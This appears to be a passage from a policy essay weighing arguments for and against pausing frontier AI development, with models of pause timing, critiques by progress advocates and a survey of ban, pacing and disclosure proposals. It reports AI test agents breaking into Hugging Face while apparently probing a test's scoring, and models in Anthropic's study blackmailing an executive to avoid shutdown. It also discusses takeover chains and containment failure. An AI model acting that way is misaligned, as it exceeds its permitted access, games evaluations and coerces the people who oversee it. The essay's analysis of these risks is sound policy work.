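A year's pause at the start would lower it by about 4.7 points even if safety research achieved nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so companies move through the later, more dangerous stages faster once it ends. More saw this catch-up as a reason to oppose a pause. Gan gets the opposite result because he assumes a given step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. He acknowledges that catching up could add to the risk if rapid steps were disproportionately dangerous.

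Safety advocates also disagree about whether to pause early or late, and the answer depends mainly on how well lessons from weak systems apply to stronger ones. In Gan's main scenario they apply fully, and the best time to pause is at the start. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end, and research on the strongest systems is three times as productive, the best time is after about nine months. Under those assumptions, a 12-month pause that moves computing power into safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points if it begins after nine months, and by 45 if it begins at the start. The difference is small, and a company that planned to pause after nine months might find it hard to stop with a valuable system almost within reach.

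A regulator can promise both a limit on the monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's scenario, no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. At 69% of his assumed productivity, companies could meet both by spending the first year entirely on safety research and then resuming development with most of their computing power still on safety. This would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so a regulator can't yet tell whether its productivity is above or below these thresholds.

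## How progress advocates answer warnings of AI catastrophe

Progress advocates answer these warnings in four main ways. Some say there is no evidence that AI will kill everyone. Others say the future is too uncertain for anyone to estimate the danger. A third group accepts that the danger may be real and wants engineers to solve it, as they have solved many of the dangers of flight. Finally, many argue that slowing AI down would create catastrophic risks of its own.

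The warnings rest on claims about how likely the harm is, how large it would be and whether anyone could undo it. A critic who disputes only the likelihood has to show that it is very low, because even a few per cent is a high chance of human extinction.

### Castro's five steps to extinction

In September 2026, days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Daniel Castro of ITIF replied in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He concludes that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% has no empirical basis. No AI system has become a self-improving agent set on eliminating humans, so there is no record from which to calculate how often that happens. No one has a tested model for estimating the probability of extinction from the abilities of today's AI either.

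He is right that the figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, but the same lack of data prevents anyone from calculating a low figure. As Taleb and colleagues argue, when the possible harm is ruin, the absence of past disasters is very little evidence of safety.

People have sometimes acted on a theory before anyone observed the harm it predicted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Other chemists could test each reaction in that theory, but nobody can run such tests on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Still, "no evidence" is reassuring only if it means that nobody has a good reason to expect the harm, not just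 that nobody has seen it.

Castro compares AI with two earlier scares. Engineers imagined "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the world, and physicists considered whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Neither disaster happened. But physicists could answer the fear about the collider because cosmic rays have been hitting the earth and the stars for billions of years, with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying them. Nobody has built the grey goo machines, so we have learned nothing about what they would do. Advanced AI differs from both cases because companies are building it and there is no similar evidence from nature that it is safe.

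In his most useful argument, Castro breaks the extinction scenario into steps. An AI system must become vastly more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People must then fail to detect or contain it, and it must overcome any remaining obstacles. He gives no probabilities, but the probability of the whole scenario is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the steps before it.

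| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all five |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

If each of the five steps has even odds, the chance that all five happen is only about 3%. That would still mean about 250 million deaths on average, counting only people now alive. Hubinger's 10% requires only that each step be somewhat more likely than not. As with More's eight conditions, the steps aren't independent, because an AI that is vastly more capable than people and has plenty of computers is much harder to contain than an ordinary one.

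Companies are also working hard to bring about two of the steps, greater capability and greater autonomy. For someone who expects them to succeed at both, only three uncertain steps remain, and at 50% each their combined probability is 12.5%. The chain is useful for finding where people disagree, but it doesn't show that the overall probability is small.

### What the Hugging Face break-in adds

Castro writes that researchers have demonstrated steps in the chain in controlled settings. One step occurred outside such a setting in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had established that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed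 mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

| Step in Castro's chain | What the break-in shows |
| --- | --- |
| Vastly greater capability | Little, since existing agents carried out the attack |
| Aims that conflict with human interests | Agents can do serious unauthorised things in pursuit of an ordinary goal |
| Autonomy and resources | Agents under test can reach real systems outside the test |
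| Failure to detect or contain | People did notice and respond, though only after the break-in |
| Overcoming the remaining obstacles | Nothing |

If someone who had given every step a 50% chance now treats the step about autonomy as certain, their total rises from 3% to 6%. For someone who had given each step 80%, the total rises from 33% to 41%. An incident that settles one step can't raise the total further unless it also changes the estimates for the other steps.

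The break-in probably should change some of these answers, because it is evidence that a developer can lose track of what its agents are doing. That matters for detection as well as autonomy. But these agents didn't keep control of anything for long, and trying to pass a test is very different from trying to take over the world. A critic can fairly say that people caught the problem and can now fix it, though a safety advocate can reply that a much more capable system might do the same thing unnoticed.

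Castro also argues that a more capable AI might be safer, because it would be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints, and that researchers could use it to find vulnerabilities and test safeguards. This is plausible for accidents caused by incompetence, but greater capability helps less if the system's aims are wrong, because such a system could recognise a dangerous action and still take it. Castro says the evidence doesn't show that growing capability "inevitably" makes AI harder to control, but the case for precaution requires only a serious chance that it does.

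He adds that driverless cars still operate under carefully defined conditions and that household robots remain limited. Those limits would protect people from an AI system that needed capable robots to cause harm, but not from one that worked through computer networks or paid people to act for it.

Castro's Center for Data Innovation article doesn't dismiss the danger altogether. Because the uncertainty remains, it calls for governments and companies to test for dangerous capabilities, improve containment and study alignment, which is close to weak precaution. The dispute is over what should happen if the tests go badly. A company that intends to act on the results needs to decide beforehand which ones would make it stop.

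### Andreessen's category error

Andreessen would reject the step about AI's aims in the argument for catastrophe. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he describes AI as something people own and control, like any other technology. His main argument, quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), is that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is "a profound category error". He says animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it, whereas AI is not a living being and has no such history.

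If Andreessen is right, the probability of catastrophe is zero and the size of the harm is irrelevant. But the safety argument doesn't require an AI to be alive or to have a survival instinct. A chess program isn't alive, and it still plays to win. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Andreessen's description of AI as something people control doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether people would keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

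He also complains that those who give the warnings offer no testable hypothesis. Researchers have since tested parts of their warnings. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published by Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave AI models control of email at an invented company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one version of the experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most runs.

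The researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the percentages don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. The models may also have been imitating stories about AI from their training. The category-error argument still fails, because software with no evolutionary past acted against the people in charge of it to keep running, whatever the reason. Blackmail would harm its victim even if the model were imitating a story.

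Much of the essay is about motives. Andreessen borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", which refers to the preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both benefited from Prohibition in the United States. In his version, sincere believers in AI doom help large companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors. This may well happen, and it is a good reason to read proposed rules closely, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Judging arguments by who profits would count against Andreessen too, since his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more the next year, according to TIME.

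In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) discuss why the free market should decide AI's future. Markets deal well with many kinds of bad product, because customers leave and courts award damages, but they deal badly with a harm much larger than the company that causes it. A firm worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its shareholders have no financial reason to prefer an accident that bankrupts the firm to one that also kills everyone. The fact that they would die too matters, but it gives them a reason to protect their own lives rather than everyone's.

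### Cowen's argument from uncertainty

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about where AI will lead, and he doesn't claim to know that it is safe. People who saw the first fires or printing presses could not have predicted their effects, and he thinks we are no better able to predict AI's. He considers extinction a distant possibility, but he thinks the same of every other specific future, so a detailed story about one of them doesn't impress him.

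Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching, he argues, people wouldn't conclude that they had nothing to worry about just because they didn't know what would happen. He adds that someone with no information about a claim should give it a 50% chance, so anyone who gives extinction a much lower chance must have a reason beyond uncertainty and should state it.

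The 50% rule is unreliable because the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. "AI kills everyone or it doesn't" gives 50%, while a list of 100 possible futures gives each of them 1%. Cowen's argument has a similar weakness, because being unsure which specific future will happen doesn't make a general outcome unlikely. If there are 100 equally likely futures and people lose control of AI in 20 of them, the chance of losing control is 20%, even though each future has only a 1% chance.

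Alexander's summary also leaves out Cowen's better argument. Cowen says Americans alive today grew up in an unusually calm period, with little radical technological change and their country's power keeping them safe. He expects that calm to end whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. In his view, since people can't choose to stay where they are, they may as well get the benefits of more intelligence, including help with other dangers. He would also rather not leave the problem of controlling AI to China.

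Cowen's argument resembles Deutsch's point that standing still isn't safe, and it has some force against a permanent ban. But it treats all uncertainty as alike, whether or not people could recover from a bad outcome. The printing press helped to spread religious wars, but societies recovered from them. A world without advanced AI would also bring nasty surprises, though people could recover from most of them. Cowen would need to show that refusing AI carries a comparable risk of irreversible harm, and agnosticism is a poor basis for that claim.

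Cowen has also asked why financial markets show so little sign of an approaching catastrophe. This question bears on how likely a catastrophe is. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expected either extinction or enormous wealth soon would see less point in saving. They would save less and borrow more, which would raise inflation-adjusted interest rates.

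In the simplest version of the theory, a 1% chance of extinction each year, or roughly 10% over ten years, adds about one percentage point to interest rates. A yearly chance of one in a thousand would add only a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from everything else that moves rates. Low rates would therefore be evidence against the view that disaster is close and likely, provided that investors had thought about the risk properly, but they would provide almost no evidence about a tail risk.

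By April 2025, Cowen had said that OpenAI's o3 model was already artificial general intelligence. But he expected AI to raise annual economic growth by only about half a percentage point, because human institutions change slowly. That forecast makes a sudden upheaval look less likely, but it also makes the growth lost to a short pause look smaller.

### When nobody can put a number on the risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful argument from uncertainty in 2024 on their site, AI Snake Oil. They aren't part of the progress movement, but its members could use the argument. A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past events or from a well-tested theory. Neither exists for human extinction by AI, so they consider the published estimates of its probability too unreliable to guide policy.

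According to a reply in Lawfare, regulators have often had to act without exact numbers, and only the most radical libertarian would want them to wait for precise figures on a catastrophe. For example, American engineers put containment buildings around early civilian nuclear reactors in the 1950s, but the first thorough estimate of the probability of a reactor accident came out in 1975. The engineers knew that a meltdown was physically possible and that a strong building would limit the damage, which was enough to justify the building.

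A containment building is expensive, but it doesn't prevent anyone from generating electricity. Banning reactors would have required a much better estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar distinction for AI, because they favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities. Stronger defences against cyberattack, for example, would be useful even if the chance of an AI takeover were zero. The uncertainty argument therefore works against measures that make sense only at a high probability, such as a ban lasting decades, but not against precautions in general. It also doesn't address the size or irreversibility of a catastrophe, which are the reasons for taking precautions when its probability is uncertain.

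### Crawford treats catastrophe as a safety problem

Jason Crawford concedes more than any of these critics. In *Draft for comment*, he writes that future technologies such as AI may threaten humanity's existence, and that such risks are the best argument against a heedless approach to progress. He favors acting before accidents happen, partly because more powerful technology can do more damage. He has called his general attitude "solutionism", which means taking a problem seriously without assuming that it will solve itself or that nobody can solve it.

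Crawford draws his solutions from the history of safety. No single device is enough, so engineers build several layers of defence. Laws that made factory owners compensate injured workers gave the owners a reason to make factories safer. The American aviation regulator encourages people to report safety incidents anonymously and treats reported violations more leniently. An AI company could copy the reporting system, which would be an obvious step after the Hugging Face break-in, since companies learn little from near misses that their competitors keep secret.

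All of these methods improve with experience. A reader of the draft objected that with existential risk, nobody can learn or recover from a mistake, which is the ruin argument in brief. Crawford's emphasis on acting early partly answers this, but he sees a limit to foresight. Nobody guessed at first that X-rays, which people can neither see nor feel, might be harmful. Beyond a certain point, he says, trying to identify dangers from theory becomes "prophecy", a term he takes from Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it.

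Predicting a sudden leap from today's AI to superintelligence seems to be prophecy in Popper's sense. If nobody can foresee that leap, nobody can foresee that researchers will find a way to control the result in time either. A government therefore can't use Popper's argument to decide whether to prepare for a catastrophe or for a solution.

Crawford relies heavily on the people who develop a technology, because they understand it best and will usually notice a danger first. His example is the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who thought of a way to spread engineered genes through a wild population and worked through how someone might misuse it before telling even his senior colleague George Church. But if developers are the best judges, critics have to take seriously both Hubinger's estimate and the warning from his colleague Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Other developers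 disagree with them, but many of those developers will become rich if AI development continues, whereas Esvelt had no such fortune at stake when he decided whether to speak.

In the draft, Crawford opposes bans on broad areas of research and any general slowdown, but he allows narrow or temporary bans. A narrow ban could cover experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, where he thinks the benefits are minor and the risks obvious. His example of a temporary ban began in 1974, when leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for the different kinds of experiment, and most of the work resumed.

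This is a larger concession than it looks, because a pause on frontier AI that ended once developers met a stated safety goal would fit Crawford's description of a temporary ban. Such a pause would be harder to carry out than the one in genetics, where biologists could make the research safer by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and had no trillion-dollar companies to restrain. There is also no agreement yet on what AI researchers would have to achieve before a pause could end.

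Crawford later revised the essay and added a discussion of sequencing, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He argues that general wealth and knowledge also help against unforeseen dangers, as a broad antiviral drug would help against a new pandemic. For AI, sequencing would mean learning to inspect and control powerful systems before building them. If that research takes longer than building the systems, keeping that order requires building them more slowly. Crawford and the safety advocates would then disagree about how far behind the safety research is, a much smaller disagreement than the one between Andreessen and Hubinger.

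### Rivals who don't slow down

Some progress advocates apply precaution to restraint itself, arguing that slowing AI could also do enormous and permanent harm. This argument doesn't depend on denying that AI could do such harm. If so, Sunstein's contradiction returns even for a rule that covers only extinction and similar disasters. Andreessen ends *Why AI Will Save the World* with a version of this argument, writing that the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI and the West won't.

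Two people outside the progress movement have set out these risks most fully. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, weighs many of the same risks in a 2026 essay and still favours trying to build the ability to slow down. He objects that critics who admit AI might kill everyone but reject restraint in every case are in effect planning to die in the cases where only restraint would save them.

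People often describe the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Carlsmith thinks this description may be wrong and gives an illustration with two countries.

| What happens | Chance of extinction | Who shapes the world if people survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Your country builds superintelligence first | 50% | Your country |
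| The rival builds it first | 60% | The rival |
| Neither country rushes | 10% | Some mixture |

Give a surviving world led by your own country a value of 1, extinction a value of 0, and a surviving world led by the rival a value of v, somewhere between them. If the rival is going to rush, building first is worth 0.5 to you and letting the rival win is worth 0.4 × v, so you should rush as well. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5. Suppose the mixed outcome is worth the average of 1 and v. Holding back is then better if

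0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2 > 0.5

This is true whenever v is above about 0.11. Your country should therefore hold back if the rival does, unless you think living under the rival's order would be barely better than extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each side wants to do what the other does, so a government that assumes its rival will race can cause a race.

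The result depends on both governments believing the numbers in the table. A government that agrees with Andreessen that the chance of extinction is zero will rush no matter what others do, which gives its rival a reason to rush too. People who dismiss the danger therefore help make the argument about rivals true.

Racing to build AI can also provoke a rival, and a government that weighs the danger of falling behind should weigh this danger too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that if other states see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States, even if the AI could never deliver the power they fear. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

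### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

Some opponents of regulation conclude that governments should subsidise safer kinds of AI instead of restricting the dangerous kinds, because nobody could verify that another country had stopped developing them. The international ban on biological weapons had this problem. It had no effective way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

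Frontier AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because only a few companies make the specialised chips it needs and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need its algorithms to become ten times as efficient, which takes a little over three halvings:

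log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months

At that rate, a project with a tenth of the computing power would reach the paused leader's level in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The estimate ranges from five to 14 months per halving, so the first project could catch up in 17 months or take nearly four years. A pause might slow this progress by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, while AI that helped with the research might speed it up.

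Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but that a pause lasting decades would be very hard to maintain. The critics' doubts about enforcement are therefore much more justified for a long ban than for a short pause.

Ending an international pause safely would also be difficult. Inside one country, a company could show a regulator why its next model was safe, and the regulator could keep the details from competitors. In a pause agreed between rivals such as the United States and China, inspectors might pass the details on. A country may refuse to reveal its best algorithms in exchange for permission to proceed, and any leaked secrets would help illegal projects catch up sooner. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle and has no firm solution.

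### Concentrated power and other side effects

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. He isn't much concerned about domestic rules, since an aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any. But a worldwide pause might need a single international AI project, or one country strong enough to force the others to comply. Whoever was in charge could end up with more power than any government has ever had. Bostrom similarly fears that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, which might be as hard to undo as extinction.

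How much the risks created by a pause count against it depends on the size of the original risk. In a hypothetical example, a pause would cut the chance of extinction from AI by a third but add a 2% chance of a permanent world dictatorship, which for simplicity counts as equally bad. For someone who puts the AI risk at 80%, the pause removes about 27 percentage points of risk and adds two. At 10%, it removes only a little over three, and below 6% it adds more risk than it removes. People who take extinction seriously can therefore reasonably disagree about a strict global regime.

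Racing also concentrates power, perhaps in one company or army, and a slower pace might give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. So the 2% in the example should be the difference a pause makes, which could be negative. Democracies that slowed down alone might also lose their lead to an authoritarian state. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this.

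Several of the other dangers on Bostrom's list come from badly designed rules. Regulators might add paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real danger. An exemption for national security could shift work from civilian companies to the military, where it would be more secret and its purpose more destructive. A government could in principle leave out the exemption, but few governments would give up military AI unless their rivals did.

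Other dangers are political. If a pause came too early and seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. If governments ignored the calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed, the public might stop listening to those who had warned of one. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. Governments can't both ignore a pause and enforce it forever, so a critic can't simply add these risks up. Bostrom also mentions that a failed campaign for a pause might win more money for safety research as a compromise.

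Slowing AI would also leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith puts these other existential risks at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would immediately end all of them, which he doubts, another year's delay would lower total risk if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

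That condition is easy to meet. On Carlsmith's figures, each decade of waiting adds about 1% of other existential risk, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. If the risk from AI is only 1%, and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the first year's delay removes 0.2 points, and waiting is worthwhile for about four years, until the remaining risk falls below about 0.5%. If AI itself makes pandemics or war more likely in the meantime, waiting stops being worthwhile sooner. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with safety advocates who want something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because removing the last fraction of a per cent of risk could take decades.

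## What AI safety proposals ask for, and whether the critique fits them

The best-known AI safety proposals range from a worldwide ban on AI research to a duty to publish a document, and the critique of precaution fits some of them much better than others. Critics often write as though everyone who worries about AI wants proof of safety before anything goes on sale. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* describes the precautionary principle as a rule that can disallow innovations until their creators prove they "will not cause any theoretical harms". Some lawmakers have proposed a rule very like this.

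### A bill that matches the description

The proposal that best fits the critique is a bill in Hawaii's legislature, which Ronald Bailey attacked in his Reason article *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*. The bill would have directed the state to "adhere to the precautionary principle" and to demand "affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers. It called for regulating any "substantial possible risk", "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". A new state office would have decided when consumers could have a new AI tool.

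The Hawaii bill's wording is nearly the definition of strong precaution that Sunstein wrote in order to attack the idea. Law & Liberty, an online magazine, uses almost the same sentence in an article against licensing AI companies. Whoever drafted the bill seems to have adopted the critics' definition as policy.

Bailey exaggerates when he says the principle makes inventors prove that a product "will never ever cause anyone anywhere harm", because the bill refers to substantial risks. Otherwise his complaint fits. The bill, which Hawaii didn't enact, covered AI products in general, including those that could never cause a catastrophe. It would also have directed the state to put "public welfare over private gain", which overlooks that a faster diagnosis benefits patients as well as the company that sells it.

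Bailey also quotes Thierer, who warned that more than 500 state AI bills threatened to derail the technology and called California's SB 1047 especially bad. The number of bills doesn't show how many demand proof of safety. Druzin and colleagues note that the AI laws other states passed mostly concern matters such as privacy, deepfakes and discrimination. SB 1047 did address catastrophes, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Early drafts would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. The final version would have required them to take reasonable care, a familiar standard in accident law, and dropped the new state agency that Thierer had objected to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

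### The main proposals side by side

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to AI research. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an American ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI. The AI Futures Project published a plan in July 2026 for the United States and China to slow AI development together, and Amodei wants the industry to pace itself. AI companies have set their own safety thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and parts of the EU's AI Act rely on disclosure and audits.

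| Proposal | Harm | Evidence | Remedy | Burden of proof | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction | A theory they think almost certainly right | Global halt to AI research | No proof would be enough for now | No set date |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Destruction or loss of control of humanity | The system's abilities | Permanent ban on superintelligence | No proof would be enough | Only repeal |
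| Sanders–Casar pause | Dangerous abilities in advanced AI | Warnings from experts and developers | Pause, then federal approval | Developer | The pause ends once safety rules exist |
| AI Futures Project plan | Loss of control; concentrated power | Expert judgment | Joint pause, then slow and open research | Shared | Confidence that AI is under control |
| Amodei's pacing | Loss of control | Developers' warnings | Outside evaluators and an agreed pace | Not assigned | No set date |
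| Company thresholds | Named dangerous abilities | The company's tests | Safeguards or a pause | The company, which is also the judge | Safeguards the company finds adequate |
| State disclosure laws | Catastrophic risks | None specific to the model | Published safety policies | Developers disclose but needn't prove safety | Only repeal |
| EU rules for the most capable models | Systemic risks | The model's abilities | Risk assessment, safeguards and reports | Developer documents its case | Only repeal |

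### Proposals for a ban

According to Reason's review of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make AI research a crime and supervise anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips, about as many as one standard AI server holds. They also want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, with air strikes if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war.

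Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest remedy, but they are almost certain of a catastrophe, so they don't need the precautionary principle to defend it. If they are right, the cures expected from superintelligence would never reach anyone. A critic therefore can't rebut them by pointing to forgone benefits and has to show that the catastrophe is unlikely. The objection that precaution itself does harm is stronger against the enforcement of their remedy. Enforcement would risk nuclear war, so their claim that the measures would make little difference to most people's daily lives is hard to accept.

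The Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence is a purer form of strong precaution. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended it in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. The moratorium would last until there was broad scientific consensus and public support for going ahead. Developers would have to persuade scientists, as under the Wingspread rule, and also the public. Consensus is a high standard because a determined minority of scientists could withhold it for decades.

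In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti rejects anything milder than a ban. He argues that testing models before release can't deal with systems that would act on their own objectives, and that no technical solution is in sight.

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His bill with Casar would forbid superintelligence permanently. That goes beyond strong precaution, which lets a developer try to prove that a system is safe.

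The rest of the bill is the kind of strong precaution critics describe. It would pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

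Much depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The definition in Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Many people would say AI models already on sale do that. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, from later that month, gives a narrower definition, under which the system must exceed human performance in most domains. Raus (2026) objects in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that there is no agreed definition and that a ban would stop AI models from improving at all.

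The bill also forbids "precursor" traits, such as an AI's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) complained that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The objection is fair for deception, since any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie, but weaker for biological weapons, because an AI that could help design them would be dangerous even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

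Some employees of AI companies support the bill, for different reasons. In the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, which is an argument for precaution. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome, so his support doesn't depend on that argument.

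According to the newspaper, the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It was still a proposal when Reason criticised it in November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Another Reason article, *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026), predicts that measures to slow AI would mostly lead to lawsuits against AI companies. That objection is odd coming from libertarians, since More and Thierer propose lawsuits as the alternative to prior approval.

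### Slowing down without stopping

The AI Futures Project calls its scenario, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China declare their computing power and stop training new models. After long negotiations, they resume training under rules that make frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. The companies keep the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, private. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

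To discourage cheating, each side builds its new data centres where the other could reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. *A short summary of AI 2040* also explains that the group didn't recommend a complete stop because treaties eventually fall apart and a longer ban gives a secret project more time to succeed. Progress advocates make both points against a pause.

The plan also takes the gains from AI into account. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". The growth forecast is as speculative as the danger, but the charge that precaution leads to stagnation hardly fits a plan that includes such rapid growth.

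Plan A's initial pause is strong precaution. Afterwards the burden of proof is mixed, because a government that objects to the other government's research must raise the matter and persuade the other to agree to a ban. Someone must also decide whether a developer's case that a system is safe is sound. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that this decision depends on human judgment, even though inspectors can count computers.

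Faster, Please!, a pro-progress newsletter, dismisses the whole scenario because it considers its premise "plainly absurd". An absurd premise may mean that no government will follow the plan, but that is a different objection from saying the plan would do harm if governments followed it. Kokotajlo partly agrees about the politics, but says in Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, but no government has adopted the plan.

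Pacing is a weaker demand than this, since it limits the speed of frontier development without stopping it. The word appears in the titles of a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

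None of these steps makes a company prove that its model is safe before building it, so they are weak precaution. Slower progress could still delay a cure, and critics can fairly ask what the delay would achieve. Some supporters of pacing ask the same question. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says it is unclear whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, but still recommends preparing for it. Pacing would apply only to AI development that could lead to "serious and irreversible harms", a stricter condition than the Rio Declaration's "serious or irreversible".

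### Company thresholds and disclosure laws

Company thresholds come close to what critics of speculative regulation say they want, because they impose restrictions only after a test finds a dangerous ability. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause. But each company judges its own results and can rewrite its own rules.

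In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. As Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its policy. It released the model anyway but reserved the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Whether or not the release was wise, OpenAI was not following a rule that stops an activity until someone proves it safe.

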